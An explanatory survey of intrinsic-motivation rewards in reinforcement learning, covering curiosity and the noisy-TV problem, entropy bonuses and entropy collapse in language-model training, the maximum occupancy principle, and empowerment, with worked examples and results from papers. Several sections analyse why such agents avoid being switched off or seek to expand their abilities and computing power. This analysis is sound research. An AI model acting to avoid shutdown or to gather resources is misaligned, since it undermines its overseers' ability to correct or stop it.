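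For example, suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds. It expects heads with a probability of 0.75, so the expected surprise of the first toss is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits are information about the coin and 0.5 bits are noise. If the toss lands tails, the agent knows the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn. Yet every further toss brings 1 bit of surprise, so the expected reward per toss is higher than it was for the first toss.

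Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching a distant goal never found it. When the researchers added a reward for curiosity, agents usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed its channel. These agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

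The problem also appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, without any television. To prevent agents from memorising the game, the researchers made the controls sometimes repeat the previous action, so an agent near a doorway couldn't tell whether its next step would take it through. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. A weak model or missing information can also make predictable events look like noise, so the problem can occur in a world without randomness.

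### Remedies for the noisy TV

Pathak's features omit things that the agent cannot influence, such as leaves. They don't solve the problem when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's own action then affects the television's picture. Some of the agents that the television slowed down in the maze used these features.

OpenAI described random network distillation as immune to the noisy TV, because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. This works for the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, since both rooms become familiar even if the agent can't predict which one it will see next. But the method still fails with a screen that keeps producing new images, because the predictor hasn't been trained on them. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested this on three gridworld tasks in which the agent's actions triggered random observations.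 Agents using distillation or Pathak's method almost never completed the tasks.

Two methods in the same tests kept working, and both used ensembles, which are sets of networks trained to predict the same thing. The bonus is how much the networks disagree. They make different guesses where data is scarce, but on pure noise they all settle on the same average, so the bonus should disappear. Joseph and colleagues call this immunity "by construction", but in their noisy version of a maze for a four-legged robot, the simpler of the two methods still explored less than it did without noise.

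Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict the next observation and the likely error in that prediction due to randomness. The agent's bonus was the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. In gridworlds with four or six rooms and a television the agent could control, agents with this bonus explored much of the environment, while agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus got stuck.

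In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to rewarding improvement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses a second network to estimate the average error the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise, the old and new models do equally badly, so the reward averages about zero.

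In a simulated 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited about 1,348 on average across three conditions: no noise, a wall of random pixels, and noise triggered by the agent's own action. That was 95 more than with the next-best method. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better. A task with a car in a valley showed more clearly that Learning Progress Monitoring explores less without noise but more with it. Without noise, agents using it covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 91% for an ensemble. With noise, coverage fell to 67% and 61%, respectively. Coverage with Pathak's method fell from 91% to 13%.

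The method also performed well in Atari games. In Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by only 3.9%, while the method that scored best without noise lost all its points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus declined gradually, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen. An agent whose restlessness has faded can therefore become restless again when its surroundings change.

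Progress is hard to measure. Bhaskara and Wang tested several bonuses on a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares each showed a fixed picture, and the other half showed random pixels. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the fixed pictures.

| Reward | Average error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Distillation applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
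| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Distillation applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

Random movement does well here because the grid has no obstacles. Even so, it is striking that four of the six bonuses were worse than no bonus. The simple version of learning progress did poorly because it judged each improvement from a single noisy observation. The best method, which Bhaskara and Wang designed, trained a separate network to estimate how much error would remain after learning. They have tested it only on this small grid, so it may not do as well in more complex environments.

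### Curiosity and empowerment in a world with lava

Even a bonus that ignored noise perfectly would not make an agent careful. *From Curiosity to Competence* compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a gridworld with lava, which ended the episode, and ice, where the agent couldn't control its movement. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

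Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information explored the most, but it often died because it kept trying to predict where it would slide on the ice and sometimes slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after recognising that it was uncontrollable, so it made more discoveries per death.

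These agents received a description of their position, but the researchers also tested agents that had to learn their own representation of the world from images. With a novelty bonus, such an agent could earn reward without going anywhere new, because its representation kept changing slightly and made old places look unfamiliar. With an information bonus, it fixated on randomly moving walls. In theory, an information bonus should not reward such noise, but the practical estimate did not separate noise from things the agent could learn.

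Empowerment didn't always keep the agent still either. In environments with random changes, the agent roamed continuously to keep its influence over what happened next. A drive that looks safe and passive in one environment can therefore produce constant activity in another. Combining empowerment with information gain gave a better balance than either alone, though the benefit was smaller for agents that learned their own representation.

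### When death is not a reset

In all these games, an agent that died could start again. None of the novelty bonuses rewarded survival directly, and the agents avoided or sought death depending on where the novelty was. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the agent lost 31 by dying and restarting. If death were permanent, it would lose all 50. An agent that understood this would have more reason to stay alive than the agents in the games as long as it still expected to find new things, but almost no reason once the novelty had run out.

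However, an agent trained only in games has no experience of permanent death. It may learn that a risky jump is worth trying because it loses only a few minutes if it fails, and then take similar risks with a real robot. It can't learn to avoid fatal risks there by trial and error, because the first failure is permanent. Game results may therefore understate how strongly a well-informed novelty-seeking agent would avoid being switched off. They also give little reason to expect a poorly informed agent to be careful.

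Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of reinforcement learning research assumes that agents can recover from every mistake. They dropped this assumption and studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable world. Such an agent can never rule out that something it has neglected would earn more reward, so it has to keep trying everything, however rarely. If each attempt at something carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is about 37% over 100 attempts and about 0.004% over 1,000.

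Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning no longer able to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever. The theorem doesn't apply to the game-playing agents, which have no such performance guarantee. It does apply to agents that have the guarantee but explore only to earn a task reward. The danger comes from exploring without limit, so removing the novelty bonus wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

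Games also limit what a restless agent can do. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for learning progress should prefer to expand its senses, abilities, memory or computing power when one of these limits its learning, provided the expansion doesn't take too many resources. The paper has no experiment to support this argument. But an Atari agent's failure to seek a better camera or a faster computer isn't evidence against it, because the agent has no way to obtain either.

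## Rewards for unpredictable behaviour

Unlike a novelty bonus, an entropy bonus need not shrink as the agent gains experience. It depends on how unpredictable the agent's next action or the result of that action is. A robot that presses one of four buttons at random earns 2 bits at every step, even once it knows exactly what each button does.

Most engineers who use entropy add a small amount of it to a task reward. In this method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the expected value of

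Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ) ]

Here r is the task reward, H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and α, the temperature, sets how much task reward a unit of entropy is worth. The formulas are simplest with natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A choice among n equally likely actions has an entropy of ln n nats.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0. The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the reward and α is the temperature. The agent picks the better action 99.995% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 73% of the time at 1, and only 52% of the time at 10.

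This randomness helps while the agent is still learning. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. An agent that tries the second button once has an 80% chance of getting nothing. If it then settles on the first button, it never learns that the second is better. With an entropy bonus, the agent loses reward by settling, so it keeps trying both.

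### Keeping language models varied during training

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). To improve a model's reasoning, developers often let it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then raise the probability of the tokens that led to correct answers.

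This training tends to cause entropy collapse, in which the model becomes nearly certain of each next token and its answers become nearly identical. Common training methods sample several answers to the same problem and compare their rewards. If all the answers are the same, so are their rewards, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes this loss of diversity as a limit on further training that hurts final performance.

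The classical remedy for collapse, described in *PAEC* (2026), is to add the entropy of each token choice, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the training objective. Choosing α is difficult because the entropy bonus is largest when the model picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary, which produces gibberish. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this maximum is about 11.8 nats per token. The coefficient must therefore be large enough to prevent collapse but small enough that correct answers still earn more reward than random text. *STARE* (2026) calls such methods highly sensitive to this choice and adds that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse.

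Too much entropy is a problem in practice. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a small search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training, and whose next two versions fell into an "entropy-explosion trap". *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) studied runs in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 training steps and stayed down. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse. Holding back updates that would raise entropy made training more stable, while holding back those that would lower it made the collapse come sooner. The second result suggests that entropy was part of the cause, and not only a symptom.

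Many developers now control entropy without rewarding it. Training methods usually cap how far a single update can change a token's probability, and Clip-Higher raises the upper cap so that unlikely tokens can gain more. Verma found that this was not enough on its own, and recommends also restricting the updates applied to the tokens that contribute most to the collapse in entropy. These methods are meant to keep entropy within a useful range, so they give a model little reason to be unpredictable for its own sake. Even when training includes an entropy bonus, the finished model runs without it.

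### Entropy as the whole goal

The maximum occupancy principle removes the task reward and keeps only the entropy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes it both as a theory of animal behaviour and as a way to build agents. Under this theory, animals find food so that they can keep moving, which reverses the usual view.

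At each step, the agent earns

−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

where π(a|s) is the probability with which it chose its action and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of the state that followed. The weights α and β set how much the two kinds of unpredictability count. If both are 1, an action chosen with probability 1/4 earns ln 4, or 1.39. If a coin toss then decides the next state, the agent earns another ln 2, or 0.69. "Occupancy" therefore has nothing to do with which places the agent has already visited. It is about how many different futures the agent spreads its behaviour over.

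The logarithm follows from a few requirements. The gain from a path should depend only on its probability, be larger for less likely paths, and change smoothly. The expected gain from a two-step path should equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that −k ln p, where p is the path's probability and k is positive, is the only function that meets all of these requirements. For example, if k is 1, one fair coin toss has an expected gain of ln 2, and two tosses have an expected gain of ln 4, which is twice ln 2.

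The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of these rewards:

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ]

To find the best policy, give each action a score Q, which is the entropy of its immediate result plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s,a) = β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′)

The best achievable value and the policy that achieves it are then

V\*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

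π\*(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/α ) / Σ_b exp( Q(s,b)/α )

Both sums run over the available actions, labelled a in the first and b in the second. An action's probability grows exponentially with its score. Every available action adds a positive amount to the sum, so even a poor option raises the value of a state slightly. The values appear on both sides of these equations, so a computer solves for them by starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the unique solution from any starting guess.

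### A junction with an off switch

A small example shows the preference for staying active. Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9, so that only the entropy of actions counts. An agent at a junction has three options. The first leads to a room where it will always have four actions at every step, and the second to a room where it will always have two. The third turns the agent off, after which its only "action" is staying off.

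In a room with n equivalent actions, the agent does best by choosing at random. It earns ln n at each step, for a total value of ln n/(1 − 0.9) = 10 ln n. The rooms are one step from the junction, so the agent multiplies their values by 0.9 and gets 9 ln 4, 9 ln 2 and 0. Since exp(9 ln n) is n⁹, the odds of the three options are 4⁹ : 2⁹ : 1, or 262,144 : 512 : 1. The agent turns itself off about 4 times in a million.

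The objective has no term for being switched off. The agent avoids it only because a switched-off agent has no further choices to make. The strength of this preference depends heavily on the discount factor γ, because the exponent in the odds is γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, the odds are only 4 : 2 : 1, and the agent turns itself off one time in seven. With γ = 0.99, it does so about once in 4 × 10⁵⁹ choices.

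Now suppose that the reward is relative entropy, which compares the agent's policy with a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among whatever actions are available, the reward for each step becomes

H(A|s) − ln n

where n is the number of available actions. The most random policy in the four-action room now earns ln 4 − ln 4 = 0. In the two-action room it earns ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, and a switched-off agent earns ln 1 − ln 1 = 0.

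| Option at the junction | Value with absolute entropy | Chance of choosing it | Value with relative entropy | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with four actions | 13.86 | 99.80% | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Room with two actions | 6.93 | 0.19% | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Off | 0 | 0.0004% | 0 | 1 in 3 |

The subtracted term exactly cancels the advantage of having more actions. Absolute entropy rewards the agent for producing randomness, and an agent with more options can produce more of it. Relative entropy penalises the agent for departing from the default, which an agent with one option can match as well as an agent with a thousand. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent with this objective in a simulated world where it needed food, it wandered at random and soon died.

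The same reasoning applies to any default policy that chooses only among the available actions. An agent can earn at most 0, which it gets by copying the default everywhere, so it turns itself off exactly as often as the default does. This matters for ordinary training because a penalty for straying from a reference policy is a common alternative to an entropy bonus, and only the entropy bonus has a built-in preference for having options and staying on. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists both as classical remedies for entropy collapse and notes that such remedies can make training unstable or limit how far the reward improves.

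A designer can accidentally restore the preference by using a default policy that always spreads its choices over four actions, even where fewer are available. The three options then give rewards of 0, ln 2 − ln 4 and ln 1 − ln 4 per step, and the odds are again 4⁹ : 2⁹ : 1. The two objectives have the same best policy because they differ only by a constant that the agent keeps receiving after it is off.

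### Whether being off really has no entropy

The agent's behaviour depends on how the designer counts actions. If the designer relabels one button in a two-action room as three identical buttons, the agent values that room as highly as a room with four distinct actions, although it can't do anything more there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that their agent spread its time differently over a simulated arena when they gave it nine actions everywhere than when they removed the moves that would take it into a wall.

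Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, makes a related objection. The agents avoid dying because the simulations treat death as a state of permanently zero entropy, whereas a real dead body falls apart and its entropy rises. He argues that under a more realistic model, death "ought to be *attractive*" to such an agent unless the model already separates the agent from its surroundings.

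At the junction, this objection works when β is 1. Suppose a switched-off agent's state keeps changing at random among eight equally likely possibilities. Being off then earns ln 8 per step, compared with ln 4 in the best room, so the odds become 4⁹ : 2⁹ : 8⁹ and the agent turns itself off 99.8% of the time. The objection is much weaker when β is 0, because only choices count then, and a machine without power can reasonably be said to make none. The agent's apparent survival instinct is therefore fairly secure when the designer rewards only unpredictable actions, but depends on details of the model when the designer also rewards unpredictable results.

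### Food, a cat, a pole and a four-legged robot

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds, with β set to 0 except when they were studying random results. In the grid and pole worlds, the agents knew the rules and the program computed the best policy directly. The researchers mainly compared the entropy agents with survival agents, which received a reward of 1 for each step alive. They often made the survival agents choose some actions at random, just enough that both kinds of agent lived equally long.

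The first world had four connected rooms, each with 25 squares and food in one corner. An agent lost one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100, and died at zero. The entropy agent roamed through all four rooms and, unless meals were small, visited every square. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness. The survival agent spent most of its time near one food source, even though it chose 45% of its actions at random. An agent that moved entirely at random starved before it saw much of the world.

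The entropy agent ate often when it could store only a little energy, and ignored the food most of the time when it could store a lot. The researchers got a very similar pattern by giving an ordinary agent a reward for eating and varying its temperature. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a reward function. That is true of these agents, but their designers chose the rules about energy and death, which determined what the agents pursued. An engineer who wanted such an agent to deliver a parcel would have to make its future options depend on the delivery.

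In the second world, a simulated mouse had a home that a cat could not enter, but the only food was outside. The mouse often drew the cat into chasing it around a wall in the middle of the open area, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving. The entropy mouse circled the wall about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded for survival used the same trick, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

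In the third environment, a cart had to keep a pole from tipping more than 36 degrees and avoid hitting the ends of its track. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright, as far from failure as possible. The entropy agent swung it from side to side and used much more of the track. Making the survival agent's actions partly random did not produce the same variety, even when the two agents survived equally long. A fixed rate of randomness stays the same near failure, whereas the entropy agent acts less randomly there than where it is safe.

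The researchers call the swinging "dancing" and say that such behaviour looks playful. The equations explain it more simply. When many actions are safe, they have similar scores, and the agent chooses almost evenly among them. When only one action avoids death, its score is far above the others, and the agent nearly always takes it.

To test whether the principle works without a known set of rules, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error, with no task reward. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin, and it travelled much further than robots rewarded for survival, which spent long periods hardly moving. When the researchers added a food source and a limited supply of energy, the robot first walked straight to the food and then wandered away from it. It also reached the food sooner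 than the survival robots. The researchers left one of the five survival robots out of this comparison because it often failed to find the food.

### When random results also count

With β above 0, the agent also earns reward when the world is unpredictable, which recreates the noisy-TV problem. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any move in it took the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents with a higher discount factor spent less, because they could not reliably get from the noisy room to food, and starving would end their later rewards. With β at 0.3, the discount factor determined whether an agent was drawn to the room or avoided it.

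The cart and robot experiments also showed that an agent that seeks varied results does not always protect itself. When the cart's controls sometimes failed on one half of its track, agents with a larger β spent more time on that half, and for some settings they died considerably sooner. The robot also spent more time in a noisy area as β rose, but this had little effect on its survival. When the noise was strong enough to make it fall, robots with a small β avoided the area.

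In another test, the agent shared a small arena with a pet that moved at random. Using a lever in a corner, the agent could open a fence or close it to confine the pet to one side. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0, and almost all the time with β equal to α. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own choices at the lever so that the pet can roam. But the objective doesn't include the pet's welfare. The pet's position is a source of unpredictable states, so the agent would have the same reason to release a bouncing ball.

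Unpredictable results are also a poor guide to useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One reveals an unknown fact about the world, and that fact fully determines the result. The other leads to one of two states at random and reveals nothing. After either action, the agent has no more choices. With α and β both at 1, the informative action has a score of 0 and the random one has a score of ln 2. The best policy therefore chooses the informative action only one time in three, whatever the discount factor, although an agent that always chose it would learn strictly more.

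### The same worlds with other drives

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agent with two others that need no task reward. One maximised empowerment, which is how much its actions could influence what it later observes. The other was based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reach the states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The designer sets how strongly the agent prefers each state, and the agent minimises expected free energy, a score that is lower when the predicted states match those preferences.

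| Agent | Four rooms with food | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of actions | Roams all four rooms and heads for food when energy is low | Swings the pole widely and uses much of the track |
| 1 per step alive | Stays mostly near one food source | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| Empowerment | Alternates between the middle of a room and its food | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| Expected free energy | Visits only a small part of the arena | Avoids large angles |

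The second and fourth rows are similar because the two approaches are equivalent under some conditions. If the world has no randomness and the agent prefers all living states equally, its score is the same at every step until it dies. The researchers prove that minimising expected free energy is then equivalent to maximising an ordinary reward for each step survived, provided that the agent discounts the future and has no time limit.

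Kiefer thinks this comparison is unfair to active inference. The agents could see everything about their world, so the part of the theory that deals with uncertainty played no role. He also argues that a fuller version of the theory includes the entropy of the agent's policy, so the agent's behaviour need not be as rigid as it was in these tests.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) deals with part of this criticism. The comparison used a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. An agent could store 30 units of energy, and each meal provided 15. Moreno-Bote also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not an independent test of the principle.

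The active inference agent now had a setting, d, that controlled how random its choices were. At d = 0.5, it was quite random and survived for an average of 539 steps. At d = 10, it was almost completely predictable and survived for 4,883, but it spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. Over this range, the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 15 squares to one over two squares.

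At d = 0.8, the two kinds of agent lived for similar lengths of time and chose their actions with similar randomness. But the entropy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time standing on food, compared with 3.8 trips and 41% for the active inference agent. No setting of d produced as many trips as the entropy agent made. This is probably because random actions can cancel out, so an agent may step unpredictably around a food source without going anywhere. The entropy agent considers how varied its whole future will be, which gives it a reason to leave when it has enough energy.

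The active inference agent's lifespan, however, rose steadily with d, matching the entropy agent's at about d = 0.8 and far exceeding it at d = 10. An agent that values survival only because it allows varied behaviour can accept more danger than one that values survival itself.

The empowerment agent reached one food source and explored only its surroundings. This result is weak evidence about empowerment in general, because the agent planned 5 steps ahead and the food sources were 8 steps apart. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 possible 5-step plans and nearly 10 million 10-step plans, so the researchers considered a longer horizon too computationally demanding. The other two agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they could consider roughly the next hundred steps.

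The active inference results also depend on the penalty for death. The preferences that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the agent implied a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100. With a penalty of 0, the less predictable agents rated a nearly starved state above a full one. With 1,382, the agents lived much longer but explored less. A penalty consistent with the agent's preferences would therefore probably widen the gap in trips and eliminate the match in lifespan at d = 0.8. The entropy agent needs no separate penalty because it loses its future entropy when it dies. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is at most 100 × ln 5, or about 161 nats.

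## Empowerment as a goal

An entropy bonus can reward variety that is mere noise. Empowerment rewards only the variety that an agent controls. In the definition by Klyubin and colleagues, the agent sends itself a message by choosing its next n actions and receives it through what it observes afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state, A₁…Aₙ are the actions, and Sₙ is the observation that follows them. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent that stands still in an open field keeps all of its empowerment.

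Mutual information can also be written as H(Sₙ|s) − H(Sₙ|A₁…Aₙ, s). *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term is high when many results are possible, and the second is high when the agent can't predict the result from its actions.

### Counting squares on a grid

If each plan has only one possible result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and doesn't move if it walks into a wall.

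| Position | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 13 squares, 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 squares, 2 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits |
| Dead | 1 state, 0 bits | 1 state, 0 bits |

There are 25 two-step plans, but many end on the same square. Going up and then down, for example, has the same result as staying put twice.

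Now suppose the agent steps onto a square where every action, including staying put, sends it to one of five squares at random. Its next position has an entropy of 2.32 bits, the same as in the open. But choosing an action doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. Partial noise removes only part of the empowerment. If moves go as intended 80% of the time and slip to each side 10% of the time, while staying put always works, one-step empowerment in the open falls to about 1.64 bits, barely more than in a corner without slips.

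This also answers the objection that a switched-off machine might have high entropy because its state keeps changing at random. No action affects those changes, so they add nothing to its empowerment.

A designer can turn this measure into a goal by rewarding the agent at each step for the empowerment of its current state. If each bit is worth one point and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, the agent gets 232 points under the one-step measure for staying in the open forever, 158 for staying in a corner, and 0 for being dead. In a small empty room, the best policy is to walk to the middle and stay there.

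### What the agent can see and how far it looks ahead

In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). Squares with high empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. The agent could therefore learn something about the whole maze from its immediate surroundings, although in a different maze something important could lie just beyond five steps.

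A longer horizon doesn't always help. With 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 squares from any starting square, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and would give it no reason to prefer one square to another. Salge, Glackin and Polani, who have surveyed this work, call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no use for a measure of its options. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's observations include a record of all its past actions, because every plan then leads to a different observation.

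Klyubin and colleagues showed that an agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense. They put a box in the middle of a room. If the agent could push the box and see it, its empowerment was highest near the box, because the agent could end up on the same square with the box in different places. If it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. If the box was fixed, it only got in the way, so empowerment was lower nearby. A designer who chooses what the agent observes therefore also chooses what it will try to control.

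### The behavioural empowerment hypothesis

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment partly as a theory of animal behaviour. According to their behavioural empowerment hypothesis, organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. They argued that whether an animal survives and reproduces gives evolution too little information to shape a separate response to every situation the animal might face. A general motive that works in many situations would be easier to evolve. It would also remain useful if the species' body or senses changed, because the formula for empowerment applies to any set of actions and observations.

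Salge, Glackin and Polani illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. They don't calculate how owning it would affect their number of descendants. Under the hypothesis, such preparedness is a rough guide to future survival and reproduction.

A dead animal can't affect anything it perceives, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death without any separate penalty for dying. But an animal that is alive and completely paralysed also has zero empowerment, so an agent with no other goal would be indifferent between death and permanent paralysis. It would also ignore any danger beyond its time horizon.

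The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Salge, Glackin and Polani say that the work so far is not conclusive and that the hypothesis in its general form may be unsuitable for experimental tests. They claim only that animals act "as if" they followed empowerment, not that animals compute it. Simulations can show that empowerment produces lifelike behaviour, but other motives can also produce it. The survival agents and entropy agents in earlier experiments also found food and avoided danger.

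### Staircases, bridges and lava

The clearest early demonstration used a simulated block world inspired by Minecraft. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani gave an agent twelve actions. It could move in four directions, pick up or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry one block at a time.

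The agent looked 15 steps ahead. There are about 15 quadrillion plans of that length, so it sampled 1,000 at random and counted how many different locations they led to. It did this for the result of each possible action and chose the action with the highest count. The agent had an exact model of the rules of its world, including what would kill it.

In the first experiment, three agents with different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a tiny world, three blocks by three and eight high.

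- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it stayed at the top.
- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
- An agent that could do neither usually stayed where it was. If it had dug down, it couldn't have climbed back out.

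The last agent's estimate of its empowerment included every place below it that it could reach by digging, so it kept those options open by never digging.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava cut the world in two, and touching the lava or standing next to it killed the agent. The agent usually took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Nobody had rewarded it for building a bridge or penalised it for dying. Picking up the block increased its options, and placing it over the lava increased them again.

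In the third, lava spread across the surface every five turns. Agents most commonly placed a block and stood on it as an island, sometimes doing nothing afterwards. Others dug a tunnel, covered the entrance and hollowed out a cave, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

These agents gathered earth only to build with it, because their empowerment counted only the locations they could reach. A second block in storage would have been useful only if it had let them reach a new location. Their perfect survival record also depends on their exact knowledge of the rules. An agent that had to learn what lava does might have died while learning it.

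### A key, a wall of bricks and a predator

Calculating empowerment exactly becomes impractical in worlds with many moving objects, and estimating it by sampling plans requires a model of the world. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced both methods with neural networks that learned from images. One network, the decoder, infers which series of actions the agent took from the situations before and after it. If the decoder is accurate, different actions must have led to visibly different results.

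The decoder gives a lower bound on the information:

I ≥ H(A) + E[log q(A | s, s′)]

Here A is the series of actions, s and s′ are the states before and after it, and q is the probability the decoder gives to the actions actually taken. In the open grid, with its five equally likely actions, a decoder that always gives each action a probability of 1/5 yields a bound of log₂ 5 − log₂ 5 = 0. A perfect decoder yields the true value, 2.32 bits. Training the decoder can therefore raise the estimate from 0 to 2.32 bits without the agent gaining any new options.

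Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in small rooms where they could also compute the exact values. The estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, such as the centre of a large room or near the doors between two rooms. They then used a horizon of five steps in more complicated worlds.

In one environment, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around a key until the agent collected it, and then near the door. The key gave the agent access to more places, though nobody had rewarded it for collecting keys or opening doors. In a corridor with flowing lava, the agent built a brick wall to protect itself. In a maze that was filling with lava, it walled off the entrance to one of the corridors.

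In the last experiment, the agent and a predator were spheres rolling over a surface with friction. When the predator caught the agent, the agent reappeared at a random location. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape. It probably avoided capture because its actions had no influence on where it would reappear. Capture wasn't permanent, so the agent wasn't strictly avoiding death.

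The paper illustrates these behaviours with individual runs and doesn't give success rates, so it shows that this kind of behaviour is possible but not how reliably it occurs.

### Empowerment in larger worlds

For a decade, most experiments stayed small. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in much larger worlds using skills, which are policies that each produce a different pattern of behaviour. A skill can react to what happens as it runs, unlike a plan fixed in advance.

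In each training run, one policy first moved the agent somewhere. The program then picked a skill at random, and the agent carried it out from there. A decoder predicted the skill from its results, which gave an estimate of how many distinguishable things the agent could do from that place. The first policy received this estimate as its reward, so it learned to reach places that were good starting points for many skills.

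| World | What the empowerment covered | What the first policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated ant and a ball in an arena | The positions and movements of both | Walk to the centre and stay there |
| The same arena | Only the position of the ball | Walk to the ball |
| A robot gripper and three blocks | Only the positions of the blocks | Move behind the blocks and stay there |
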